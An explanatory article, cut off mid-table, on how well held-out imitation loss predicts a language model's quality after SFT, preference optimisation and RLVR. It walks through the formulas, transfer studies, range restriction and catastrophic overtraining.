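# When held-out imitation loss misleads about downstream alignment quality

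## What is held-out imitation loss, and why are checkpoints chosen by it?

Developers train a language model first to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce answers that people or automatic checks score highly. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular points in training, and start each later stage from one of them. Running every candidate checkpoint through all the remaining stages would take too much compute, so developers look for a proxy signal, a measurement that takes little compute and predicts how a checkpoint would turn out after those stages.

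Held-out imitation loss, also known as validation loss, is an obvious candidate for choosing checkpoints. It is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to example text outside its training data. A low loss means that the model put high probability on what the writers of that text wrote. The loss does not measure the answers the model itself will produce, or its behaviour after more training. Researchers call the earlier stage and its measures upstream, and the later stage or task downstream. The loss can mislead when researchers use it to predict downstream results.

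### The training pipeline

Few developers publish the whole sequence. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team decided what to keep at each stage. The stages include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses; preference optimisation, which trains it on judgements of which response is better; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains it on its own responses, scored by an automatic check such as a unit test.

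| Stage | Training material | How the Olmo 3 developers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, papers and code | Data mixture picked by the held-out loss of small trial models |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens, richer in maths, code and instructions | Benchmarks, plus a trial round of SFT |
| SFT | Responses to about 2.3 million prompts | Several learning rates compared on benchmarks, then informal test questions, then a merge of two checkpoints |
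| Preference optimisation | About 200,000 pairs of responses | Learning rates and dataset sizes compared on benchmarks, then informal test questions |
| RLVR | About 105,000 prompts with automatic scoring | For the largest model, the best run, continued until compute ran short |

Loss appears only in the first row, as bits-per-byte, which is the negative log-likelihood of a reference answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes puts models with different tokenizers on the same scale. The developers trained many 30-million-parameter models on different data mixtures and kept the mixture with the lowest predicted average bits-per-byte.

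A newer open model, Instella-MoE, followed much the same order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) shows the model's training loss falling to about 1.7 over 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. From mid-training on, the developers relied on benchmarks. They averaged the weights of three mid-training variants, and the merged model scored 80.9 across twelve benchmarks, against 79.7 for the best single variant. Once pretraining is over, large open projects mostly do not pick checkpoints by loss alone, though the alternative takes more evaluation time.

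### From probabilities to a loss

Take a prompt $x$ and a reference response $y$ of $T$ tokens. The token-level cross-entropy is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the reference. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, the same information on another scale. In pretraining the sum runs over every token of a document. In SFT, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, explains, developers keep the formula but usually count only the assistant's tokens and leave out the user's.

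Suppose the prompt asks how many eggs make a dozen, and the reference response has four tokens: "The", "answer", "is", "12". The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 0.223, 0.105 and 1.609, which add up to 2.631. Dividing by four gives a loss of 0.658 and a perplexity of 1.93, so on average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. About 61% of the total comes from the last token, the only one that carries the answer.

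Averaged over all the text that a source might produce, cross-entropy splits into two parts. Let $p$ be the true distribution of responses in the data. Since $-\ln q = -\ln p + \ln(p/q)$, averaging both sides over $p$ gives

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that no model can remove because people word the same answer in many ways. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is zero only when the two match.

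Only the sum can be measured. Held-out responses are drawn from $p$, and the model gives $q$ for each one, which is enough to estimate the sum. Calculating either term on the right also requires the value of $p$ itself, the probability that the writers would have produced exactly that response, which nobody knows. For example, a question in one dataset might have a single right answer, to which a model gives probability 0.5, while a question in another has two equally common answers, to which a model gives 0.5 each. The loss is 0.693 in both cases, even though the first model puts half its probability on wrong answers and the second matches the writers' distribution exactly.

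Data entropy adds the same amount to the loss of every checkpoint tested on the same text, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It cancels when one checkpoint's loss is subtracted from another's, and the result estimates the difference in their KL divergences. A single loss doesn't estimate a checkpoint's KL divergence because it includes the entropy, and losses on different datasets can't be compared this way because the entropy may differ.

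### Why developers like it

Computing the loss takes one pass over a fixed text, with no sampling and no judge. Task success can take far more work to measure. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated household, the researchers saved 16 checkpoints from each of 15 training runs and had every checkpoint play 96 games eight times. Choosing which checkpoints to test properly therefore took more than 184,000 episodes.

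In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), the researchers logged held-out loss every 200 steps but could run full agent tests on at most four checkpoints per run. Selecting by loss alone would have meant choosing step 600 every time. Of the three runs they tested at more than one checkpoint, two did best at the final step, 1,396.

The loss is also smooth. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 10%, a test that scores only the model's most likely answer may count a failure both times, while the loss on the correct answer falls by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Small models often score no better than chance on maths and code benchmarks, so Ettinger and colleagues adopted bits-per-byte to get a usable signal from them.

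The loss also keeps falling after benchmarks saturate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure across developers and published OpenAI's results for 13 base models on one held-out set of the company's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from those results that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

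Finally, pretraining and SFT minimise the same loss on their training text, and the held-out version shows whether the improvement carries over to new text. When training loss keeps falling but held-out loss starts to rise, the standard diagnosis is overfitting and the standard advice is to stop training.

### What the later stages optimise

The training objective changes after SFT. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the objectives for one small model, OLMo 2 1B, in order: cross-entropy in mid-training, cross-entropy on the assistant's tokens in SFT, a preference loss, and then a reward from a verifier.

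A reward model learns from human comparisons to score responses. Annotators read two responses to a prompt $x$ and mark one as chosen, $y_c$, and the other as rejected, $y_r$. The reward model, typically a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number $r$, predicts the probability of that choice as $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the chosen response scores one point higher, the predicted probability is 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to increase the average score of its own responses, minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from a reference model, usually the starting checkpoint. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in cross-entropy because it averages over the model's responses rather than the data.

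Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. It compares the current model $\pi$ with a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the two ratios. At the first step $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, so the loss starts at $\ln 2$ whichever checkpoint the developer picked. What drives learning is the contrast within each pair. Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on a set of chosen responses lowered a development model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO, which paired such responses with much weaker ones, raised it to 72.9.

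Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for RLVR. The model samples a group of responses to one prompt, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25, so the correct ones get +0.75 and the others −0.25. The update raises the probability of tokens in the correct responses and lowers it for tokens in the others, and a clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability. The original version also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Ettinger and colleagues dropped that step because it gives too much weight to questions that are much too easy or much too hard. If every response fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

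A starting checkpoint for RLVR therefore has to succeed at least occasionally. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct, measures this. To estimate it, draw $n \geq k$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ responses that contain no correct one, which makes the estimate unbiased. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and $k = 5$, the estimate is $1 - 56/252 = 0.78$. The simpler formula $1 - (1 - c/n)^k$ gives 0.67 and is too low on average.

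### Three assumptions

Picking the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss makes sense if the held-out text comes from the same distribution as the text the model will handle in use, if the goal is to assign high probability to reference text, and if no further training follows. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Held-out text can differ from the text a model handles in use, both in topic and in the tokens that precede each prediction. OpenAI's figures measure how well its models predict OpenAI's code, and they apply to medical advice only as far as prediction of the two kinds of text improves together. When a developer computes the loss, the model predicts each token from the reference response's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from what it has already written, including any mistakes.

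Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They argued that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely, and they chose their SFT checkpoint by reward-model score. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) formally defines an SFT run as a series of checkpoints whose cross-entropy to the target data never rises, and an RLVR run as a series whose expected reward never falls. These definitions allow expected reward to fall during an SFT run and cross-entropy to rise during an RLVR run.

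*Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the context for coding agents. The last checkpoint matched its teacher's wording most closely but compressed the least. The developers released an earlier checkpoint, the only one to pass all four of their tests on real workloads. The five candidates scored within a few points of each other, so the example is more useful for showing how close imitation can mislead than for estimating how much quality is lost.

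The assumption of no further training is false for most pretraining checkpoints. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, although he considers it an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Equal losses can therefore precede very different final models, but because the two models' later training differed, this comparison does not show that loss is useless for choosing between two starting checkpoints.

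To compare starting checkpoints fairly, a developer has to run the same later training stage from each one. The Olmo 3 team did this on a small scale with its trial SFT rounds. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on adapting DeepSeek-V4 models to operations research, uses validation loss as one of several criteria and also tests directly whether SFT from the new checkpoint beats SFT from the original.

### Alignment and capability

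Alignment quality is how well the final model follows instructions, satisfies human preferences and avoids harmful behaviour, measured on its own responses. Ouyang and colleagues counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, truthful and harmless. Their main measure was how often labellers preferred its responses to those of a baseline, on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the measure is noisy, and it reflects the preferences of a few dozen contractors.

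Researchers now often have another model judge the responses. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think on the same 76 tasks, which were designed to reveal behaviour such as seeking power as a means to other goals. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a second model rescored them all to check GPT-4o's judgments.

Much of the evidence about checkpoints measures something other than alignment. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models to find out which SFT checkpoints do best after RLVR, measuring success by accuracy on seven maths benchmarks. A signal that predicts maths accuracy might also predict harmlessness, but that would need testing. Of the 17 scores that Ettinger and colleagues report for their 7-billion-parameter Think model, 13 cover maths,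 reasoning, coding and knowledge, two cover instruction-following, one covers chat and one covers safety. The last four scores did not all change in the same direction after DPO, which raised chat from 43.9 to 50.6 and safety from 65.8 to 67.7 but lowered both instruction-following scores by about two points.

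## How well does upstream performance predict performance after transfer?

Transfer means training a model on one task and then using it on another, usually after more training, as in the move from pretraining to SFT. Researchers test how well upstream performance predicts downstream performance by scoring many models before and after transfer. Upstream scores predict well when the models share their training data and differ widely in loss, but poorly when the models have similar losses or learned from different objectives. They are therefore a poor guide for choosing between late checkpoints of one run, which have similar losses.

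### Saturation in image models

The finding that upstream gains eventually stop helping comes from image classifiers. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) gathered results from more than 4,800 experiments, most of which other researchers had run for their own purposes. The models were 2,974 Vision Transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers and 249 ResNets, ranging from ten million to ten billion parameters. Each had learned to classify images from either JFT (303 million images in 18,000 classes) or ImageNet21K (14 million images in 21,000 classes). The upstream measure was accuracy on that task, which is related to held-out loss but not the same.

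The more than 20 downstream tasks included recognising car models, pet breeds, land use in aerial photographs and tissue types in microscope slides. For most comparisons, the researchers froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on its internal features, a method called linear probing. They trained it on between one and 25 labelled images per class.

Downstream accuracy rose with upstream accuracy and then levelled off, for many tasks well below 100%. Writing $e_{US}$ and $e_{DS}$ for the upstream and downstream error rates, Abnar and colleagues fitted the curve

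$$e_{DS} = k\,(e_{US})^{\alpha} + e_{IR}$$

with separate values of $k$, $\alpha$ and $e_{IR}$ for each combination of tasks and number of labelled images. The last term is a floor. It is the downstream error that the curve predicts for a model that makes no upstream errors at all.

The two curves below use made-up values to show what a floor does. Both use $\alpha = 1$ and start at a downstream error of 40%. One has no floor ($k = 1$) and the other has a floor of 20% ($k = 0.5$).

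| Upstream error | Downstream error, no floor | Downstream error, 20% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.5% |

Without the floor, three successive halvings of the upstream error would each halve the downstream error, but with the floor they cut it by a quarter, then a sixth, then a tenth. If each halving also multiplies the compute bill, the developer spends more each time for a smaller improvement.

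The floor for a given task moved when the researchers changed the upstream dataset or the number of labelled images, so it is not just noise in the downstream task, such as images that could reasonably carry two labels. They also trained the classifier on features from earlier layers of the network. The last layer worked best for tasks close to the upstream one, but layers 5 and 6 worked better for the tissue slides, which suggests that the fine distinctions in the top layers were of no use for that task.

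Two details limit what a developer can infer from the curve. The researchers fitted it to the upper edge of the scatter, which is the best downstream accuracy any model reached at each level of upstream accuracy. Many models fell far below that edge, and a model with higher upstream accuracy often did worse downstream than one with lower upstream accuracy. Also, to test the curve's predictions, the researchers fitted it to models with upstream accuracy below 45% and checked it on models between 45% and 50%. A floor at 100% upstream accuracy is far outside that range, although performance on several tasks had already levelled off within it.

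When Abnar and colleagues varied only the amount of data, the size of the model or the length of training, the results fell along a single curve, so upstream accuracy accounted for nearly all of the effect of scale on downstream performance. Changing other training settings moved models off that curve.

The effect of pretraining on transfer also depends on how much of the model is retrained. *Rethinking Supervised Pre-training for Better Downstream Transferring* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compared standard image pretraining with a method that preserves differences between images of the same class. With linear probing on nine datasets, the new method averaged 78.6% and the standard one 67.6%. When the whole network was retrained, the averages were 88.8% and 88.1%. SFT often updates all of a language model's weights, so weak features may do less harm than linear probing suggests. But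 Abnar and colleagues still saw saturation when they retrained every layer on 1,000 examples per task.

### When lower upstream accuracy helped

Developers of image models usually discard the head before transfer. This is the final layer, which turns the model's features into a choice among the upstream classes. Abnar and colleagues varied the weight decay on the head, a penalty that keeps its weights small, while holding the penalty on the rest of the network at 0.01. As they raised the head's weight decay, upstream accuracy rose and then fell. On some downstream tasks, accuracy kept improving after upstream accuracy had started to fall.

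Their explanation is that a head with small weights can do less to separate the classes, so the layers below have to separate them more cleanly. To check this, they measured the margin, the gap between the score for the correct class and the highest score for a wrong one. As the penalty rose, the margin shrank at the head and grew in the layer just beneath it. Discarding the head then loses less of what the model has learned. Lowering the head's learning rate had much the same effect.

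The benefit was largest when the new classifier had only one labelled image per class, and it persisted when the researchers doubled the training length. The best penalty differed between downstream tasks, so no single checkpoint was best for all of them.

This mechanism does not apply directly to language models, because SFT normally keeps the output layer, so nothing stored there is discarded. Still, two language models with similar upstream scores can store what they have learned in different parts of the network, and we cannot tell where from the score.

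### Where loss does predict benchmark scores

For language models, there is strong evidence that loss predicts downstream performance when the training data stays the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and architecture. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks by prompting, without fine-tuning. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they reached that loss by being larger or by training for longer.

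Du and colleagues tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens in three long training runs, of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 for trivia questions and −0.804 for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a better score.

Loss correlates less strongly with MMLU accuracy because accuracy is flat over part of the range of losses. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Accuracy stayed around that level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then it climbed. Performance on a second exam and two sets of maths problems started to improve at about the same loss. The flat stretch remained when the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option instead of accuracy. A developer comparing two models with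 losses of 2.6 and 2.3 therefore could not have used the difference to predict which would do better on MMLU.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, turned the relationship into an equation. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three datasets of mostly web text, and related the loss $L$ to the average error over 17 benchmark tasks:

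$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error of a model with a very high loss, and $k$ and $\gamma$ come from the fit. In this equation, the same drop in loss reduces the error more when the loss is already low. If $\gamma$ were 1, lowering the loss from 2.5 to 2.0 would reduce the error 1.65 times as much as lowering it from 3.0 to 2.5. Improvement slows only because the loss gets harder to reduce as it approaches the entropy of the data.

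Using models that took a twentieth of the compute, Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05% of its true value on one training dataset, 0.14% on another and 2.9% on the third. Leaving the largest of the smaller models out of the fit raised the 0.05% discrepancy to 10.6%. The researchers had also chosen tasks on which a small model could already beat chance by at least ten percentage points, which avoids flat stretches like the one on MMLU.

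*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) credits Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) with showing that pretraining loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, training settings, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays fixed.

This is good evidence that a developer who scales up a known recipe can use loss to forecast general capability. It is weaker evidence about what happens after SFT or preference optimisation. Gadre and colleagues did not fine-tune their models and listed the effect of post-training as an open question.

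### Averages and single tasks

Average error can be easy to predict even when error on individual tests is not. Gadre and colleagues predicted the same 6.9-billion-parameter models' error on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage. Their predictions were off by 26% to 82% of the true value, depending on the training data.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed those experiments, looking separately at each of the 46 tasks with results. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend.

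The two papers are consistent, because prediction errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Together they suggest more confidence in predictions of general capability, which is something like an average over many tasks, than in predictions of whether a model refuses to help with a dangerous request. Refusal is closer to a single task, and a good fit to the average is no evidence that refusals follow the same curve.

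The choice of held-out text can also change which model looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models did better at a given loss on C4's web text, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on code in 100 programming languages. This is probably because RedPajama includes more code, so a model trained on C4 has to be stronger overall to reach the same loss on code.

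This is a problem for anyone who uses loss to choose between data mixtures. The Olmo 3 developers reduce it by measuring bits-per-byte on benchmark answers, which are closer to the tasks they cared about than general web text is, but their ranking of mixtures still depends on which questions they included.

### Loss and translation quality after fine-tuning

In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained a three-billion-parameter model on web text in one or two languages, then fine-tuned checkpoints on translation. They measured the results with cross-entropy on reference translations and with translation scores such as BLEU, which counts how many words and phrases the model's translation shares with a reference.

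When the pretraining text was half English and half French, more pretraining improved both cross-entropy and translation scores for English-to-French translation. When the text was all English and the fine-tuning set was fairly small, cross-entropy kept improving, but the translation scores fluctuated and sometimes fell. A developer looking only at cross-entropy would have concluded that the extra English text was worth adding.

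This result is important because the researchers measured the loss on the translation task itself, after fine-tuning. The held-out text therefore came from the right domain, and no later training stage could have interfered. The gap must come from the difference between giving a reference translation high probability and writing a good translation.

Isik and colleagues saw loss and translation scores disagree only when the pretraining data was poorly matched to the task, and those models translated poorly anyway. When the fine-tuning set was large enough, pretraining made little difference to translation quality. They recommend fine-tuning a few checkpoints during pretraining and plotting the translation scores. If the scores improve steadily, it is possible to forecast later ones, while erratic scores suggest that the pretraining data does not suit the task.

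### Comparing models of the same size

Most of the evidence that loss predicts performance after transfer comes from models that differ in scale, but developers often need to choose between candidates of the same size. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, built 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining for 100 billion tokens in different ways. They fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task, then tested whether a given proxy correctly predicted which version was better in each of the 1,225 pairs.

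| Proxy signal | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with retrieved text | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on masked spans of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score on questions with retrieved text | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Classifier combining five proxies | 75% | 73% | 75% |

Ordinary perplexity picked the better model less than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. The few-shot score measures how well a model performs without fine-tuning when its prompt includes five worked examples. The researchers trained the classifier to weigh the proxies using some of the models, then tested it on the rest. On those test models, the few-shot score alone picked the better model in 68% to 72% of pairs.

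A signal that is wrong two times out of three is still informative, because reversing its predictions would make it right two times out of three. The errors probably arise from how the 50 models differed. Thirty-five of them came from combining seven training objectives with five learning rates, and some of those objectives did not involve ordinary next-token prediction. One such objective is span corruption, in which the model fills in missing stretches of text. A model trained this way had a next-token perplexity of about 3.3 and scored 75.3 on commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning. A model trained on next-token prediction had a much better perplexity, about 2.5, but scored 69.8. The second model had an advantage on perplexity because it was trained on the task that perplexity measures.

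The result therefore shows that perplexity is a poor way to compare models with different training objectives. A developer whose candidates all learned by next-token prediction would not necessarily be wrong two times out of three. Five of the models used next-token prediction on the same data and differed only in learning rate. Among these, the one with the best perplexity had the lowest commonsense score, which hints at the same problem, but the difference was about a point and could easily be noise.

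Even the better proxies were unreliable for closely matched models. Zeng and colleagues sorted the pairs of models by the gap in their performance after fine-tuning. The classifier was right about half the time for the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and about 90% of the time for the fifth with the largest. It always ranked the best model among its top seven or eight, which is good enough to shorten a list of candidates but not to pick the best one.

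### Checkpoints from a single run

Zeng and colleagues tested only the final checkpoint of each model. Two studies from 2026 tracked checkpoints during training, but neither used models of ordinary text.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (Sagawa and Kojima, 2026) studies models that read molecules as strings of symbols. The models are pretrained to fill in masked symbols, and the loss is the average cross-entropy on held-out molecules. The 36 downstream tasks are predictions of molecular properties. The researchers varied model size, amount of data, and length of training one at a time.

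Across seven model sizes, from 60,000 to 204 million parameters, lower loss was associated with better downstream results on most tasks. More data improved results at first, but beyond about 2.7 billion tokens they levelled off or got worse, even though the loss kept falling. The third comparison, which is the closest to a developer's choice of checkpoint, covered 17 checkpoints from one run of a 4.9-million-parameter model that passed through its training data four times. With linear probing, lower loss was associated with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks. Downstream performance peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the data.

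With full fine-tuning, performance levelled off early instead of clearly declining. Retraining the whole network similarly narrowed the gaps between image models. Sagawa and Kojima also tried two alternatives to loss, one based on the sharpness of the pretraining loss and one on the direction in which training pushes the weights, but neither reliably predicted downstream performance.

The other study concerns EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes ten models with 5.8 million to 1.97 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained them to predict masked stretches of signal, then fine-tuned them on 23 classification tasks. Larger models did better after full fine-tuning. On one collection of recordings, average accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points from the smallest size to the largest.

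As a 46-million-parameter model trained longer on the same collection, its loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 between two checkpoints, but its average accuracy after fine-tuning also fell, from 59.05% to 57.07%. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have given up accuracy equal to most of what a larger model could add. Researchers who see a similar decline in language models after very long pretraining call it catastrophic overtraining.

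These figures have two weaknesses. First, the researchers picked the earlier checkpoint because it had the highest average score in its run, and the highest of several noisy scores usually overstates true performance a little. Second, they measured loss on the training data, which the model went through dozens of times. The model may have been memorising recordings, in which case held-out loss might have stopped falling and alerted the researchers. The chemistry result does not have this second weakness, since Sagawa and Kojima used held-out loss.

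A second EEG model lost about two points in the same way, with declines on 16 of the 23 tasks. If each task's score were equally likely to rise or fall, 16 or more would fall about 5% of the time. That suggests a real decline, but comparing against a run's best checkpoint makes this many declines more likely.

### Why model sizes and checkpoints can disagree

It may seem odd that loss can predict so well across model sizes and so badly within a run. Some simple statistics explains part of it. Suppose that a model's downstream score $S$ depends on its loss $L$ in a straight line, plus an amount $u$ that has nothing to do with loss, such as luck in fine-tuning:

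$$S = a - bL + u$$

The correlation between loss and score is then

$$r = \frac{-b\,\sigma_L}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_u^2}}$$

where $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the loss among the models in the comparison and $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of $u$.

For illustration, suppose each additional unit of loss lowers the downstream score by 10 points, and luck has a standard deviation of 1 point. Across a family of model sizes, the standard deviation of loss might be 0.5, which gives a correlation of −0.98. Among the late checkpoints of one run, it might be only 0.02, which gives −0.20. Loss has the same effect on the score in both cases, but the late checkpoints differ too little in loss for that effect to stand out from luck.

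Lourie and colleagues found an example of range restriction, in which a trend is hidden because the data cover too narrow a range. Scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend with loss in one set of models, but they did in another set that covered a wider range of losses.

It also explains why performance tracked loss so closely across Du and colleagues' checkpoints, even though they came from only three runs. Those checkpoints covered training from its early stages to trillions of tokens, so their losses differed a great deal. Comparing checkpoints from one run becomes a problem only when they all come from the end of the run, where their losses are similar.

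But range restriction can only hide a relationship, not reverse it, except by chance. With 17 checkpoints and a true correlation of −0.20, the measured correlation would have the wrong sign about a fifth of the time. Sagawa and Kojima found the wrong sign on 26 of 36 tasks. The tasks share the same checkpoints, so they are not 36 independent tests, but range restriction alone is a poor explanation for reversals on most of them.

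The rest of the explanation may be that other things change along with the loss. Suppose that longer training also does some damage that the loss does not register, so that each epoch (one pass through the data) costs $d$ points. With $T$ for the number of epochs,

$$S = a - bL - dT + u$$

When researchers compare model sizes after the same number of epochs, $T$ is the same for all of them and the damage does not affect the ranking. Within a run, $T$ rises as $L$ falls, so the score can rise and then fall while the loss keeps improving. For example, with $b$ still at 10 and $d$ at 0.1, if the loss falls by 0.5 over the first ten epochs, the score gains 5 points from the lower loss and loses 1 to the damage. If the loss falls by only 0.05 over the last ten, the score gains half a point and loses 1.

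Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds would help to separate the two explanations. Averaged over enough repeats, the checkpoint with the lower loss should score higher if narrow range is the only problem, but should still score lower if longer training has done damage. The chemistry and EEG researchers each averaged over three seeds and still saw declines, which favours damage, though averaging over three seeds reduces the typical chance error in a score by less than half.

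## Can longer pretraining make the fine-tuned model worse?

Longer pretraining can make a fine-tuned language model worse, at least when the model is small and has already been trained on a very large amount of text. Springer, Goyal and colleagues named this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). Past some number of pretraining tokens, further pretraining lowers the model's performance after SFT or another change to its weights. The held-out loss keeps falling, so a developer who watched only that loss would miss the problem.

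The problem matters because developers now pretrain small models for a very long time. The usual recommendation for getting the most from a fixed amount of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers exceed it because a small model with extra training costs less to run than a larger one. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### The OLMo checkpoints

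The Allen Institute published checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an early one-billion-parameter relative of Olmo 3. Springer and colleagues took six of them, trained on 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, and ran SFT from each using only the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH, a set of about 180,000 instructions, each with a chosen and a rejected response. For every checkpoint they tried seven learning rates, which set how far each update moves the weights. They kept the one that gave the best instruction-following and averaged three runs.

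The researchers measured instruction-following with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares two models' responses to the same instruction. Models are usually compared against GPT-4, but it would have won almost every time, so the researchers instead used another OLMo-1B that they had fine-tuned on the same data. They also ran general benchmarks such as ARC, a set of school science questions.

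Before fine-tuning, the model's scores on every benchmark rose with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, which put it roughly level with the 1.5-trillion-token version. Fine-tuning on a second instruction dataset, TULU, produced a similar decline. When the checkpoints were instead fine-tuned to answer questions about images, that skill kept improving with more pretraining, but scores on some text benchmarks fell.

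These losses are small, although the effect is called catastrophic. They also depend heavily on the last two checkpoints of a single pretraining run. Repeating the fine-tuning three times reduces the effect of random variation in fine-tuning, but not in pretraining. The learning rate was also still falling between those checkpoints, so they differ in more than the number of pretraining tokens.

Seven-billion-parameter models put through the same procedure showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only mildly reassuring, because 3 trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter, while the one-billion-parameter model got worse at around 2,500.

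### Adding noise to the weights

To remove the difference in learning rates, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Every model completed a full learning rate schedule that ended at zero.

The researchers first tested a change unrelated to any task. They added Gaussian noise to the weights, in proportion to the size of each layer's weights before training, and measured how much the perplexity on held-out web text rose. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining, an effect they call progressive sensitivity.

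The loss after the change is the original loss plus the damage from the change. With more pretraining, the original loss falls and the damage grows. The made-up values below show how the two can combine, assuming that doubling the size of the change quadruples the damage.

| Pretraining tokens | Loss before the change | After a small change | After a change twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 3.65 | 3.67 | 3.73 |
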